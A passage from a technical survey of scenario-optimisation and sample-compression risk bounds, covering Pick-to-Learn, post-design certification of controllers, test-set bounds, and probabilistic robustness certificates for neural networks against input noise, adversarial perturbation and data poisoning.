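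The compression bound does not depend on how many state variables the system has. For a system with eight state variables, training took 0.28 seconds and the bound was 1.9%, which corresponds to one or two trajectories. That system was easier than the one with two variables, whose trajectories move towards the unsafe region before they turn away.

The number of samples needed by an earlier method from Nejati and colleagues depends heavily on the number of state variables. On a motor with two, it needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes, while the new algorithm needed 1,000 trajectories and 0.9 seconds. But the earlier method establishes with 99% confidence that every trajectory is safe, while the new one allows 1% of them to fail. Each sample in the earlier method is also only a pair of successive states, not a full trajectory. On a system with four variables, the earlier method could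 guarantee a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ even with 10¹⁹ samples, while the new one gave a bound of 2.04% from 1,000 trajectories.

### Pick-to-Learn

*Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* notes that until recently deep networks had no compression scheme. In *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023) introduced a scheme that works with any learning algorithm. Rickard and colleagues regard their algorithm as a concrete procedure of this kind.

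Pick-to-Learn runs the learner inside an extra loop. It starts with a fixed initial model and an empty compression set. In each round it evaluates the model on every training point outside the set, adds the point with the worst result to the set, and trains the model on the set. It stops when the model is good enough on all the points still outside the set.

The loop satisfies preference because deleting a point that was never the worst does not change which point is the worst in any round. This requires reproducible training, so the engineer has to fix the random seed and a tie-breaking rule. When the loop ends, the model does not fail on any point outside the set, and the count is the size of the set. If the loop stops after picking 200 of 10,000 points, the bound with β = 10⁻⁴ is 2.7%.

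Each pick requires another round of training. Noisy data lead to many picks, because the loop continues until the model fits even the mislabelled points outside the set. The engineer can instead fix the number of picks in advance and add the remaining failures to the count. With 150 picks and ten failures, the count is 160. If the engineer chooses the stopping point after seeing the bounds, they must divide β among the stopping points considered.

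In 2023, Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on the MNIST digits and a synthetic regression problem, and claimed tight bounds and better performance after training. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, extended compression bounds from yes-or-no failures to real-valued losses. Their version of Pick-to-Learn for classification stops once the network gives the correct label a probability above one half on every remaining point. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) builds on these bounds for networks that learn continually.

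*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) applies the loop to estimates of the states a system can reach. It ranks points by error approximately instead of exactly, and uses conformal prediction to calibrate the ranking and obtain the final guarantee.

### Relaxation without convexity

An engineer who can solve a non-convex program exactly does not need a special training algorithm. In their 2023 work on relaxation, Garatti and Campi keep the penalty for slack but no longer require the cost and constraints to be convex. They count every scenario that the solution violates, plus enough of the satisfied ones to reproduce the solution.

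This gives the correct count of one for the planner choosing between a cheap and an expensive plan. With N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 2.9%.

Deleting the satisfied scenarios one at a time and re-solving the program each time can take a lot of computing time. For a network it would mean retraining once per data point, and almost every deletion would change the weights.

### Replacing the program with a convex one

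In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) avoid the repeated solving when the constraints have the form g(x) ≤ b(δ), with the decision x and the scenario δ on separate sides. They illustrate this with unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power stations to run in each hour of a day and at what output. The problem is non-convex because stations are either on or off and cannot run at certain outputs.

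Each scenario is one day's demand, hour by hour. Let Dₜ be the highest recorded demand in hour t. A schedule meets the demand on every recorded day exactly when its output is at least Dₜ in every hour. Such a schedule can fall short on a new day only if demand exceeds Dₜ in at least one of the 24 hours, so its risk is at most the probability of such a day.

The records are the solution of a convex program with 24 variables. To bound its risk, the engineer counts the days that hold at least one record and computes ε for that number. The binomial formula for 24 variables also gives a bound, which is fixed before the data arrive. For any functions g and b, Gallo and colleagues replace each of the q constraints with its strictest recorded limit. This gives a convex program with q variables, however many variables x has.

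Both bounds hold for every schedule that meets the recorded demand, so the solver does not have to find the cheapest one. The engineer can compute the bounds before solving the scheduling program. They can be higher than necessary if operating limits force the stations to produce more than Dₜ in some hours, because demand on a new day can then exceed Dₜ without causing a shortage.

Gallo and colleagues tested the method with demand data for 2,870 weekdays in Spain from 2014 to 2024. The schedule covered four generating units and had 480 variables, 384 of them binary. They solved 12 problems, each based on about 360 days, which were half the weekdays from three consecutive calendar months over those years. With that many days and β = 10⁻⁶, the binomial formula gives a bound of about 15%.

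Counting the record days took half a millisecond. Deleting days one at a time and solving the scheduling program again took four hours and 33 minutes on average, and gave the same count for some of the 12 problems and a slightly lower count for others. The measured failure rate on the other half of the days was below all the bounds. But demand on successive days is not independent, and both halves came from the same months, so this does not test how the schedules would perform in a later year.

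The same approach can reduce the amount of data needed. To guarantee a risk of at most 10% with β = 10⁻⁶, the binomial formula requires 533 days of data. Gallo and colleagues also collected data in stages and stopped once few enough of the days held records. In 100 runs, they never needed more than 376 days of data.

The constraint must keep x and δ separate. The investor's portfolio problem does not have this form, because its constraint multiplies the shares by the losses. Barrier functions do not have it either, because their constraints depend jointly on the network's weights and the trajectory.

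### Perturbed data without convexity

Rickard and colleagues, Berger, and Gallo and colleagues bound the ordinary risk. Campi and colleagues give adversarial bounds for convex programs and expect them to extend to non-convex ones, but do not prove it.

An upper bound on the adversarial risk follows from the compression theory of Campi and Garatti. Like the compression bound for classifiers, their theorem allows any definition of failure, including failure on a perturbed version of a data point. The count then consists of the compression set plus every other training point with a perturbed version that fails. Preference still holds because it does not depend on how the engineer defines failure. The lower bound does not follow in the same way, because it needs further conditions on the compression rule and the distribution.

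For example, suppose training has selected 20 of 1,000 trajectories, and the barrier function satisfies its condition on all the others. With β = 10⁻⁵, the bound on the ordinary risk is 5.1%. If small errors in the recorded states would make the function fail on 30 of the unselected trajectories, the count rises from 20 to 50 and the bound on the adversarial risk is 9.3%. The engineer can also include perturbations in training. For instance, Pick-to-Learn could rank the trajectories by their worst perturbed version and continue until the function satisfies its condition on every perturbed version of the unselected trajectories.

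The extension is even simpler for unit commitment. If demand in any hour can be up to r higher than recorded, the engineer adds r to all 24 hourly maxima and schedules for the higher demand. The maxima still come from the same days, so the bound stays the same and now applies to the adversarial risk.

With a neural network, the difficulty is finding which training points have a failing version. As with a grid, the engineer can safely overcount these points by using a limit on how fast the network's output can change, but if the limit is loose, the count may include most of the training set.

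## Controllers checked for properties the design did not impose

The compression bound for neural networks allows any definition of failure, as long as the engineer adds the failures to the count. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) develops this idea for decision rules in general and applies it to controllers. An engineer designs a controller from sampled systems to meet one requirement, and later asks how often it will meet another. The engineer can use the same scenarios to certify the new property, without changing the controller.

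A decision is baseline appropriate for a scenario if it meets the requirement that guided the design, and post-design appropriate if it meets the requirement the engineer checks afterwards. For example, the design might require the controller to stabilise the plant (the system it controls), and the later check might require it to do so with a given margin. The baseline risk and the post-design risk are the probabilities of failing these two requirements on a new scenario.

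*Post-Design Verification in the Scenario Approach*, a 2025 conference paper by the same three researchers, gives reasons for checking a property after the design is done. The engineer may have thought a hacker too unlikely to design against, but still want to know how much harm one could do. A controller that guarantees a certain level of performance may often exceed it. The property may also be too hard to impose directly, so the engineer designs for a simpler substitute and then checks the original.

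### Why the complexity is not enough

The complexity bounds the baseline risk because the decision has to change whenever it fails the baseline requirement on an added scenario. The decision does not have to change when it fails the later requirement. Suppose a controller is determined by four of 2,000 sampled plants, and the later requirement is so strict that the controller fails it on every plant. The complexity is still four, but the post-design risk is 100%.

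The count that replaces the complexity has two parts. The engineer takes a group of scenarios that reproduces the decision and from which no scenario can be dropped, and adds every other scenario on which the decision fails the later requirement. If s is the total, then with probability at least 1 − β over training sets

post-design risk ≤ ε(s),

where ε is the function from the compression bound.

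Several groups of scenarios may reproduce the same decision, and the smallest group does not always give the smallest total. Suppose scenarios 1 and 2 reproduce the controller, scenarios 3, 4 and 5 also reproduce it, and the controller fails the later requirement only on 3, 4 and 5. Adding the failed scenarios to the first group gives a count of five, while the second group already contains them, so its count stays at three. Either count is valid, because ε increases with the count.

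The theorem assumes that the decision rule satisfies the three consistency conditions for the baseline requirement. It places no conditions on the later requirement and does not assume convexity or a probability density. The proof pairs the decision with the number of scenarios that fail the later requirement, much as Garatti and Campi did for relaxed programs. A pair is acceptable for a new scenario only if the decision meets both requirements, so ε(s) bounds the probability of failing at least one of them.

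Even for a post-design check, the engineer has to state the requirement before studying the data, or choose it from a list fixed in advance and divide β among the list's entries. Otherwise, the engineer could write a requirement that only the 2,000 sampled plants meet. It would have no failures in the training set, yet almost every new plant would fail it.

### What a lower bound needs

A lower bound requires that, with probability one, only one irreducible group of scenarios reproduces the decision. If the later requirement is also stricter than the baseline one, failing either requirement is the same as failing the later one. The two-sided theorem then gives

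ε₋(s) ≤ post-design risk ≤ ε₊(s)

with confidence 1 − β.

If a decision can fail the baseline requirement and still meet the later one, ε₋(s) may be too high as a lower bound on the risk of failing the later one. The probability of failing at least one requirement is at most the sum of the two risks, so the engineer can subtract ε(s₀), an upper bound on the baseline risk, where s₀ is the baseline complexity. The lower bound becomes ε₋(s) − ε(s₀), with confidence 1 − 2β because it relies on two certificates.

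### Keeping an aircraft steady at lower cost

The H₂ norm is a standard measure of how strongly noise affects a system's output. For a linear system, the square of this norm also equals the total squared output after a single impulse. Carè and colleagues apply this second form to the sideways motion of an aircraft. The state x consists of the bank angle, its rate of change, the sideslip angle and the yaw rate, and the controller u = Kx moves the rudder and the ailerons. Seven parameters of the aircraft are uncertain. The cost J adds up xᵀSx + uᵀRu over time as the aircraft recovers from an initial state x₀, with S = 0.01·I and R = I, where I is the identity matrix.

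The design chooses K together with a positive definite matrix P. It minimises x₀ᵀPx₀ subject to

(Aᵢ + BK)ᵀP + P(Aᵢ + BK) ⪯ −(S + KᵀRK)

for each of 2,000 sampled aircraft, where Aᵢ and B describe how aircraft i moves. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. This constraint makes xᵀPx fall at least as fast as the cost accumulates. The quantity starts at x₀ᵀPx₀ and cannot go below zero, so the total cost is at most x₀ᵀPx₀.

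The solution guarantees a cost of at most 12.04 for every sampled aircraft and is determined by four of them. With β = 10⁻⁷, the baseline risk is at most 1.53%. A change of variables makes the program convex with 18 variables, and the a priori formula then gives a risk bound of 2.4%.

Carè and colleagues then asked how often the cost would be at least 20% lower. They divided the right side of the constraint by γ = 0.8, which requires xᵀPx to fall at least 1.25 times as fast as the cost accumulates. An aircraft that satisfies this stricter constraint has a cost of at most 0.8 × 12.04 = 9.63. Of the 2,000 aircraft, 71 violate it. Adding the four that determine the controller gives a count of 75, which bounds the post-design risk at 6.94%.

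The stricter constraint is sufficient but not necessary for the lower cost, so some of the 71 aircraft may still have a cost below 9.63. The engineer could compute each aircraft's actual cost under the finished controller and count only the aircraft above 9.63, which can lower the bound but never raise it.

For the stricter constraint itself, the two-sided theorem would also give a lower bound of about 1.7%. The group of four was unique in the simulation, but the theorem requires such a group to be unique with probability one.

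Carè and colleagues describe γ as predefined, but they turned to this check because 12.04 seemed rather high. An engineer who wants to choose γ after seeing the design could list 100 values beforehand and divide β among them, which raises the bound for γ = 0.8 from 6.9% to 7.4%.

### Placing the poles of a pendulum

A controller must keep a pendulum balanced upright when the pendulum's mass, rod length and friction are uncertain. The motion depends on the poles of the controlled pendulum, which are the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the controller and the pendulum. Carè and colleagues want every pole to have a real part of at most −0.7 and a damping coefficient of at least 0.5, but this property is too awkward to impose during the design. A pole with real part −0.7 contributes a motion that decays like e^(−0.7t), so its size halves about once a second. The bound on the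 damping coefficient limits oscillation.

Roots depend on coefficients in a complicated way, so the design uses a substitute. It starts from the reference polynomial

s⁴ + 8s³ + 32s² + 48s + 36,

whose roots, −1 ± j and −3 ± 3j (where j is the imaginary unit), lie well inside the desired region. A linear program chooses the four controller coefficients so that the polynomials of 2,000 sampled pendulums stay close to this one. For each of the four coefficients below s⁴, it records the largest deviation over the sample, and it minimises the sum of these deviations. A new pendulum fails the baseline requirement if any of its coefficients deviates by more than the recorded maximum.

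Eight scenarios determine the solution, which gives a baseline risk of at most 1.64% with β = 10⁻⁵. The program also has eight variables, so the a priori formula gives a tighter bound of 1.3%. Both bounds apply to the coefficients, not the poles. The recorded range for the last coefficient is 36 ± 22.4, wide enough for some poles to leave the desired region.

Apart from the eight, 191 sampled pendulums have a pole outside the region, so the count is 199. Neither requirement implies the other, because a pendulum can have unusual coefficients and still have well-placed poles. The lower bound is therefore 6.71% − 1.64% = 5.07%, and the upper bound is 13.91%. (The paper also prints 13.56%, which corresponds to a count of 193.)

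Carè and colleagues repeated the check for less demanding regions without redesigning the controller.

| Largest real part allowed | Count | Bounds on the post-design risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 199 | 5.07–13.91% |
| −0.6 | 130 | 2.32–9.85% |
| −0.5 | 46 | 0–4.66% |
| −0.4 | 14 | 0–2.17% |

Accepting −0.4 instead of −0.7 lowers the upper bound by more than a factor of six, but disturbances take about 75% longer to settle. All four rows hold simultaneously with confidence of at least 1 − 5β, or 99.995%, counting β once for each region and once for the baseline bound that all the rows share.

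### From one threshold to the whole distribution

When a number such as a cost or a distance measures performance, the engineer can repeat the check for many thresholds. For each threshold ℓ, the later requirement is that the cost does not exceed ℓ. If s(ℓ) is the resulting count, then

P(cost ≤ ℓ) ≥ 1 − ε(s(ℓ)).

If h thresholds are fixed in advance, all these bounds hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − hβ. Since P(cost ≤ ℓ) cannot fall as ℓ rises, the bound at each threshold also holds up to the next. Together, the bounds form a step function that lies below the entire cumulative distribution function of the cost.

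When the conditions for lower bounds on the risk hold, a second staircase lies above the function. If r of the thresholds require subtracting the baseline bound, Carè and colleagues give a confidence of 1 − (h + r)β for the two staircases together. As with the pendulum, the baseline bound is the same each time, so its β needs to be counted only once.

The example is a system with two state variables. Five control inputs, fixed in advance, should bring its state close to the origin. The data are 1,000 samples of the uncertain matrix that governs the motion. A relaxed program minimises a limit on the state's final distance from the origin, plus a penalty of ρ for each unit by which a sample's distance exceeds that limit. With ρ = 1, the state ends within 0.15 of the origin for every sample. With ρ = 0.05, the limit falls to 0.07, but 18 samples exceed it.

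Carè and colleagues computed both staircases for each solution at 100 thresholds with β = 10⁻⁷, for an overall confidence of 99.999%. Under the solution that protects every sample, the system mostly ends more than 0.05 from the origin. Under the relaxed solution, it mostly ends closer than that, but the tail of large distances may be heavier. On 100,000 new samples, both measured distributions lay between their staircases.

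The method gives the least information about the tail. With 1,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁷, the upper bound on the risk is about 2% even at a threshold that no sample exceeds. The staircases therefore put no limit on how large the distance could be in the worst 2% of cases.

### A flight path tuned on two winds

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) extended the same count to Pick-to-Learn, the loop that trains on the worst remaining scenario until none fails. The guarantee holds even if the design method relies on a false assumption, for example that a disturbance is independent over time.

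*Pick-to-Learn Calibration of an MPC Policy for an Origin-to-Destination Flight Problem* (Campi and Garatti, 2026) applies Pick-to-Learn to an aircraft that must fly 20 units through crosswinds and avoid a zone with poor radio connectivity. The aircraft uses model predictive control, which plans a short distance ahead at every step and carries out only the first action. Its planner ignores the wind, but two tuning parameters determine how strongly the aircraft steers towards a line away from the zone.

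Out of 400 simulated winds, the loop picked the one with the largest violation, measured by the area of the flight path inside the zone, and tuned the parameters for it. One other wind still caused a violation. After the loop added it and retuned the parameters, the aircraft avoided the zone in all 400 cases. With a compression set of two and β = 10⁻⁵, the risk of entering the zone is at most 4.8%.

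Campi and Garatti then moved the zone 0.125 units towards the flight path. Fourteen of the other 398 flights entered it, so the count is 16 and the bound on the risk is 11.4%. Only three stayed inside for ten or more consecutive time steps, and if only those are treated as failures, the count is five and the bound 6.4%. They also checked flight distance. 105 flights were longer than 20.05 units, which gives a count of 107 and, with β = 10⁻⁷, bounds the risk of exceeding that distance at 41.2%. Repeating this check for 100 distances gives a staircase-shaped lower bound on the cumulative distribution of flight distance, with 99.999% confidence.

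### Robustness as a later property

Moving the zone towards the aircraft has the same effect as moving the whole flight path towards the zone. The 11.4% bound therefore also applies to the probability of entering the original zone if an unmodelled error shifts the path by 0.125 units. The same approach applies to any perturbation that the design ignored. The requirement checked after the design is that the decision works on every version of a scenario in its adversarial region, so the post-design risk is the adversarial risk.

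For the clean sinc band with ρ = 4, this gives a count of 24, the same as the theorem of Campi and colleagues. The one-sided bound is 10.5%, compared with 10.8% from the two-sided theorem.

The adversarial theorems and the post-design upper bound differ more in their conditions than in their counts. The adversarial theorems apply to convex relaxed programs and assume that, with probability one, no training version of a new point lies exactly on the boundary. The post-design upper bound needs neither condition, so it also covers non-convex programs that the engineer can solve exactly and classifiers with discrete labels, where the boundary assumption can fail. But it requires the engineer to find a group of scenarios that reproduces the decision. In the convex case, the adversarial theorems make this easy because the engineer only has to check each point against the boundary.

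For the lower bound, the two approaches lead to nearly the same condition. Suppose the baseline requirement covers the training versions Â and the later requirement covers the region A. The later requirement is stricter whenever A contains Â, which is the condition Campi and colleagues impose. When Â extends beyond A, they give no lower bound, but Carè and colleagues still give ε₋(s) − ε(s₀).

This extra bound is often zero. If an engineer trains on perturbed versions that include the clean point and then asks about the ordinary risk, every point that fails the later requirement also fails the baseline one. The counts s and s₀ are then equal, so the difference cannot be positive. The bound is useful only when many more points fail somewhere in A than the baseline complexity includes.

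## Trained networks certified with fresh samples

For a network trained by ordinary gradient descent, counting support elements gives a bound close to 100%. The engineer can instead treat the trained network as fixed and test it on data not used to train it.

### The test-set bound

Suppose a fixed solution has risk V, and the engineer tests it on M fresh points from P. Each test is an independent trial that fails with probability V, so the probability of at most r failures is

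B(V) = Σ C(M, i) Vⁱ (1 − V)ᴹ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r.

This probability falls as V rises. After finding r failures, the engineer solves B(V) = β for V and uses the solution as the bound. If the true risk were above this bound, the probability of r or fewer failures would be below β.

With no failures, the equation is (1 − V)ᴹ = β, so the bound is 1 − β^(1/M). For 250 held-out points and β = 10⁻⁴, this is 3.6%. One failure raises it to 4.6%, and three raise it to 6.2%. Shang and You compare this exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, with the simpler Chernoff bound r/M + √(ln(1/β)/(2M)), which is much looser, at 13.6% for 250 points with no failures.

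To bound the adversarial risk, the engineer counts a test point as a failure if the solution fails anywhere in that point's adversarial region. Missing some of these failures makes the bound too low, as it does in the counting method. But the test-set bound doesn't require convexity, a probability density or an exact optimum. Unlike the wait-and-judge bound, it also holds for each training set separately, because its confidence level refers only to the random draw of the test points.

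### Is it worth holding out half the data?

An engineer with 500 points can train on all of them and count the support elements, or train on 250 and test on the other 250. If the solution has three support elements, the count bounds the failure probability at 3.8%. A test with no failures bounds it at 3.6%, but such a result would be lucky.

If a program's solution is always determined by three points, like the band around the patients, the solution from 250 points is safe on the other 250 only if the three points that determine the solution for all 500 are in the training half, which has a probability of about 12%. On average, about three of the 250 held-out points fail, and with three failures the bound is 6.2%. With ten support elements and ten failures, the bound is 10.7%, compared with 6.3% from counting support elements on all 500 points. Splitting the data also roughly doubles the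 average risk of the three-point solution, from 3/501 to 3/251, and retraining on all 500 points after the test would produce a new solution that the test has not certified.

Holding out data works better when the solution depends on many points but would fail on few. For example, the barrier function for the partly unsafe system had a bound of 38.7%, although only about 1.3% of trajectories were unsafe. If the engineer held out 500 of the 1,000 trajectories and the function failed on seven of them, the bound would be 5.1% with the same β. A test set is also the natural choice when a simulator can easily produce fresh data, or when training stops too early to identify the support elements.

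### Using the count and the test together

An engineer who has both a count and a test result does not have to discard either. Shang and You derive a bound for convex programs from N training points, k support elements, M fresh points and r failures. It comes from solving

β/(N + 1) · Σ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ · B(1 − t), with the sum over m from k to N,

and the bound is 1 − t. Without B(1 − t), this is the wait-and-judge equation. The additional factor is the probability that a solution with risk 1 − t fails on at most r of the M fresh points. It is never above one, so the test can lower the bound from the count but cannot raise it.

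The table compares the options for 500 points, β = 10⁻⁴ and three support elements.

| Use of the 500 points | Bound with no test failures | Bound with three test failures |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 250, test on 250, use only the test | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Train on 250, test on 250, use both | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Train on all 500, use only the count | 3.8% (no test) | 3.8% (no test) |

The combined bound is below 3.8% only when the test has at most one failure. For a program whose solution always depends on three points, this happens about 31% of the time, so training on all the data is usually better. The combined bound is more useful when solving the program with all the data would take too long, or when more data arrive after training.

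Shang and You tested their bound on a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion, with 18 decision variables, 500 training scenarios, 500 validation scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶. In one run, the solution had three support elements and failed on two validation scenarios. The bound was 8.9% before training, 4.9% using the number of support elements alone, 3.8% using the validation results alone and 2.7% using both together.

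They then repeated the experiment 2,000 times for each of several sample sizes and measured how far each bound exceeded the true risk. With 500 training scenarios, the average gap was 4.1 percentage points for the count alone. With 100 validation scenarios, it was 14.0 points for the test alone and 3.4 for the combination. With 1,000 validation scenarios, these gaps fell to 2.2 and 1.7 points. As the validation set grows, the test therefore replaces the count as the main contributor to the combined bound.

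The guarantee covers one design followed by one validation. Shang and You warn against repeating the validation, with the same solution or a new one, until the result is satisfactory.

### Random noise around one input

Fresh samples can also be perturbed versions of a single input. In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) consider a trained network whose input is random with a known distribution, such as an image with sensor noise. They call a·y + b the safety level of the output y, which is safe if this level is at least zero. In a classifier, the safety level could be the score of the correct class minus that of another class.

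Anderson and Sojoudi want to find a region that contains most of the possible outputs and to show that the region is safe. They draw N noisy inputs, compute the outputs y₁, ..., y_N and choose a set h(θ), such as a ball or an ellipsoid, by maximising

r(θ) − λv(θ), subject to yⱼ lying in h(θ) for every sample j,

where r(θ) is the lowest safety level anywhere in the set and v(θ) measures its size. If the resulting set contains at least a share 1 − ε of all possible outputs and r(θ) ≥ 0, the output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. A small λ favours a high safety level, and a large λ favours a small set.

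Choosing the smallest set first and checking its safety afterwards can fail unnecessarily. Suppose the outputs lie on a line segment just inside the safe region and parallel to its boundary. The smallest disk around them crosses the boundary, so the check fails even though every output is safe. A program that also rewards the safety level can move or reshape the set to avoid this.

If the engineer needs only the safety certificate, λ is zero and the set can be a half-space with a fixed direction. The solution is the lowest safety level among the samples. This program has one decision variable, so the binomial formula reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ = β, the same equation as for a test without failures. With β = 10⁻⁴, 917 noisy inputs are enough for ε = 1%.

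Such a certificate covers random noise but not deliberate attacks, which can change a classifier's score far more. For example, a linear classifier for images of 28 × 28 pixels might give every pixel a weight of +1 or −1. If each pixel changes by a random amount between −r and r, the score typically changes by about 16r. An attacker who changes each pixel by r in the most harmful direction changes the score by 784r. If an image's score is 100r from the boundary, random noise will practically never change the predicted class, but an attacker can do so by changing each pixel by about r/8.

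Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random uncertainty is often more realistic than worst-case uncertainty. Their argument is reasonable for sensor noise, but not for inputs that an attacker designs to deceive the network.

### Confidence and worst-case robustness

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) combines random sampling with a worst-case check. The method samples inputs from the whole population and measures how far each one is from the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class. This distance is called the input's robustness. It doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, so a wrong prediction can be very robust.

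No useful classifier can have a robustness of at least ρ at every input, because a small change can move an input near a class boundary across it. Blohm and colleagues therefore require this robustness only for predictions with a confidence of at least κ, where confidence is the softmax probability that the network assigns to its predicted class. They expect confident predictions to be more robust, because changing them requires a larger change in the network's output.

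Each sampled input becomes a point in a plane, with its robustness on one axis and its confidence on the other. For any ρ and κ, the counterexamples are the inputs with robustness below ρ and confidence of at least κ, which form a quadrant of the plane. A sample is an ε-net if it has at least one point in every quadrant whose probability is at least ε. So if an ε-net has no point in a quadrant, the probability of that quadrant must be below ε.

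The quadrants have a VC dimension of two, however complicated the classifier is. With probability at least 1 − β, a random sample of s inputs is an ε-net if

s ≥ 2/(ε ln 2) · (ln(1/β) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))).

The number of pixels, classes or network weights does not appear in this formula.

The probability of counterexamples can be low simply because very few inputs reach confidence κ, so Blohm and colleagues also require at least a share p of the population to reach κ. The probability that a confident input has robustness below ρ is then less than ε/p. They use the same sample to find the highest confidence that enough inputs reach, and split β equally between this step and the ε-net.

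With ε = 0.01%, p = 1% and β = 1%, the bound is 1% and the sample size is 989,534. For a single pair of ρ and κ chosen in advance, a test set of about 53,000 inputs without a counterexample would give the same ε with the same half of β. The ε-net needs about 19 times as many inputs because it covers all pairs at once. Lowering β from 1% to 10⁻⁴ would increase the ε-net's sample size by about 14%.

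The engineer can therefore read off a certified robustness for each confidence level, which is the lowest robustness among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence. These values form a staircase when plotted against confidence. The 1% bound applies to all inputs above a given confidence taken together, so inputs right at that level may fail more often. For inputs at any confidence the staircase covers, Blohm and colleagues bound the probability of falling below the staircase by ε times the number of steps, which is 0.6% for 60 steps.

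The counting method gives a much smaller bound. The staircase is a solution computed from the sample and determined only by the points at its corners. A new input falls below the staircase exactly when adding it would change the staircase. The compression bound therefore applies, with the number of corners as the count. For a complete staircase with 60 corners, the same sample and β = 1%, the bound is about 0.009%.

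### Attack search or formal proof

Blohm and colleagues measure robustness in two ways. One is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in small steps until the predicted class changes. The other is auto_LiRPA, a verification tool that computes limits on the network's outputs over a box of inputs. A binary search finds the largest box around the image for which these limits prove that the class cannot change.

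The PGD attack can miss a closer counterexample, so the distance it finds is at least as large as the true robustness. The proof tool, auto_LiRPA, may fail to verify a safe box, so the radius it reports is at most the true robustness. A certificate based on auto_LiRPA therefore also holds for the true robustness, while one based on PGD covers only this particular attack.

Proving robustness with auto_LiRPA takes much longer than checking it with PGD. For an MNIST network with about 1.7 million parameters, auto_LiRPA took about four hours for 31,635 images. Because the proofs take so long, Blohm and colleagues relaxed ε to 0.25% and p to 5%, which gives a bound of 5% instead of 1%. With PGD, they could check almost a million images on a CIFAR-10 network with about 9.5 million parameters. This took 39 minutes after standard training and about five hours after training with TRADES, a method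 that improves robustness to attacks. Earlier methods that prove global robustness for every confident input are limited to networks with a few hundred parameters.

### How the certificates performed on test images

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half with standard training and half with TRADES. They computed 230 certificates and compared each with 10,000 test images. For 211 of the certificates, the test images were consistent with the certificate at every confidence level. The staircases also differed clearly between standard and TRADES training.

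The 19 apparent violations are 8.3% of the runs, while β was 1%. Blohm and colleagues attribute many of them to individual splits of the data. They get five violations in 180 runs, or 2.8%, when they leave out the two experimental settings with the most violations. But they chose those settings after seeing the results, so 8.3% is the fairer figure.

Some apparent violations do not show that a certificate was false. At the highest certified confidence, only about 130 of the 10,000 test images remain, so two failures push the observed rate above 1%. Two violations with auto_LiRPA also come from a limit that was too strict. Blohm and colleagues allowed ten failures per step of the staircase, but the correct limit for 10,000 images at ε = 0.25% is 25 per step. The worst of these runs had 44 failures, well below the 75 that even a three-step staircase would allow.

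A larger problem is that the sampled images were not independent. Blohm and colleagues made them by adding Gaussian noise to a validation set, which for CIFAR-10 contained 10,000 images. Almost a million noisy copies of those images contain less information about new images than a million different photographs would. With only the 10,000 originals, the formula would give ε = 0.72% instead of 0.01%, and the bound for a group making up 1% of the population would be 72% instead of 1%.

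They also prove a bound for samples from a slightly different distribution. This bound is (ε + Λ)/(p − Λ), where Λ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. With ε = 0.01% and p = 1%, a distance of only 0.1% raises the bound from 1% to 12%. Nobody knows this distance for the noisy copies, so the evidence that the certificates carry over to new images comes from the test results rather than the theorem.

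### Certifying training against poisoned data

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data to make the trained model worse. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, 2026) applies scenario optimisation to the training process. It treats training as a system whose state is the network's weights, which change at each step. The weights are unsafe if the model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold.

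Like Rickard and colleagues, they use a barrier function, but theirs assigns a number B(x, t) to the weights x after t steps. For a chosen probability q, it has to satisfy three conditions:

- B is at most 1 − q for all initial weights.
- B is at least 1 for all unsafe weights at the end of training.
- The expected value of B does not increase from one training step to the next, for any poisoning within the permitted size.

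The expected value of B at the end of training is then at most 1 − q. If B is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the final weights are unsafe with probability at most 1 − q. This probability is over the randomness in training, such as the order of the data.

*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 preprint by Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, describes the sampling for the same approach in detail, using a simpler barrier function without the random elements. They train a model thousands of times on data with different amounts of poison, use these runs to fit a neural network as the barrier function, and then check it on fresh runs. The check is a scenario program with one decision variable, the margin by which the conditions hold, so the number of fresh runs again comes from (1 − ε)ᴺ = β.

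One experiment used 4,000 runs to fit the barrier function for an MNIST network and 1,800 to check it. With β = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.5%, it certified 90% accuracy when an attack changes every training image by up to 0.13 per pixel. The largest change the network had withstood in the sampled runs was 0.14.

In this guarantee, a scenario is a poisoned training run, not a data point as in the certificates for bands and classifiers. A failure is a loss of accuracy on a fixed test set. The 0.5% is therefore a share of training runs, not of new images. A model that passes can still misclassify up to 10% of the test images.

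The researchers also created the distribution themselves by choosing the attacks and their strengths. The scenario program allows violations in a share ε of the sampled cases, although Taheri and colleagues describe the guarantee as covering worst-case poisoning. A real attacker does not draw a poisoning at random and may look for exactly the violating cases, so a low failure rate over samples does not exclude a successful attack, as with random input noise.

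The barrier condition has to hold at every training step, but the scenario program checks single steps from initial or final weights. Even if each step violates the condition with probability at most ε, the probability of a violation somewhere in a long run can be much higher. Testing complete runs is simpler and avoids this problem. If all 1,800 fresh runs end with an accuracy of at least 90%, the test-set bound limits the share of unsafe runs to 0.5% without any barrier function. If the engineer lowers the permitted poisoning and tries again after a failed check, β has to cover all the attempts.

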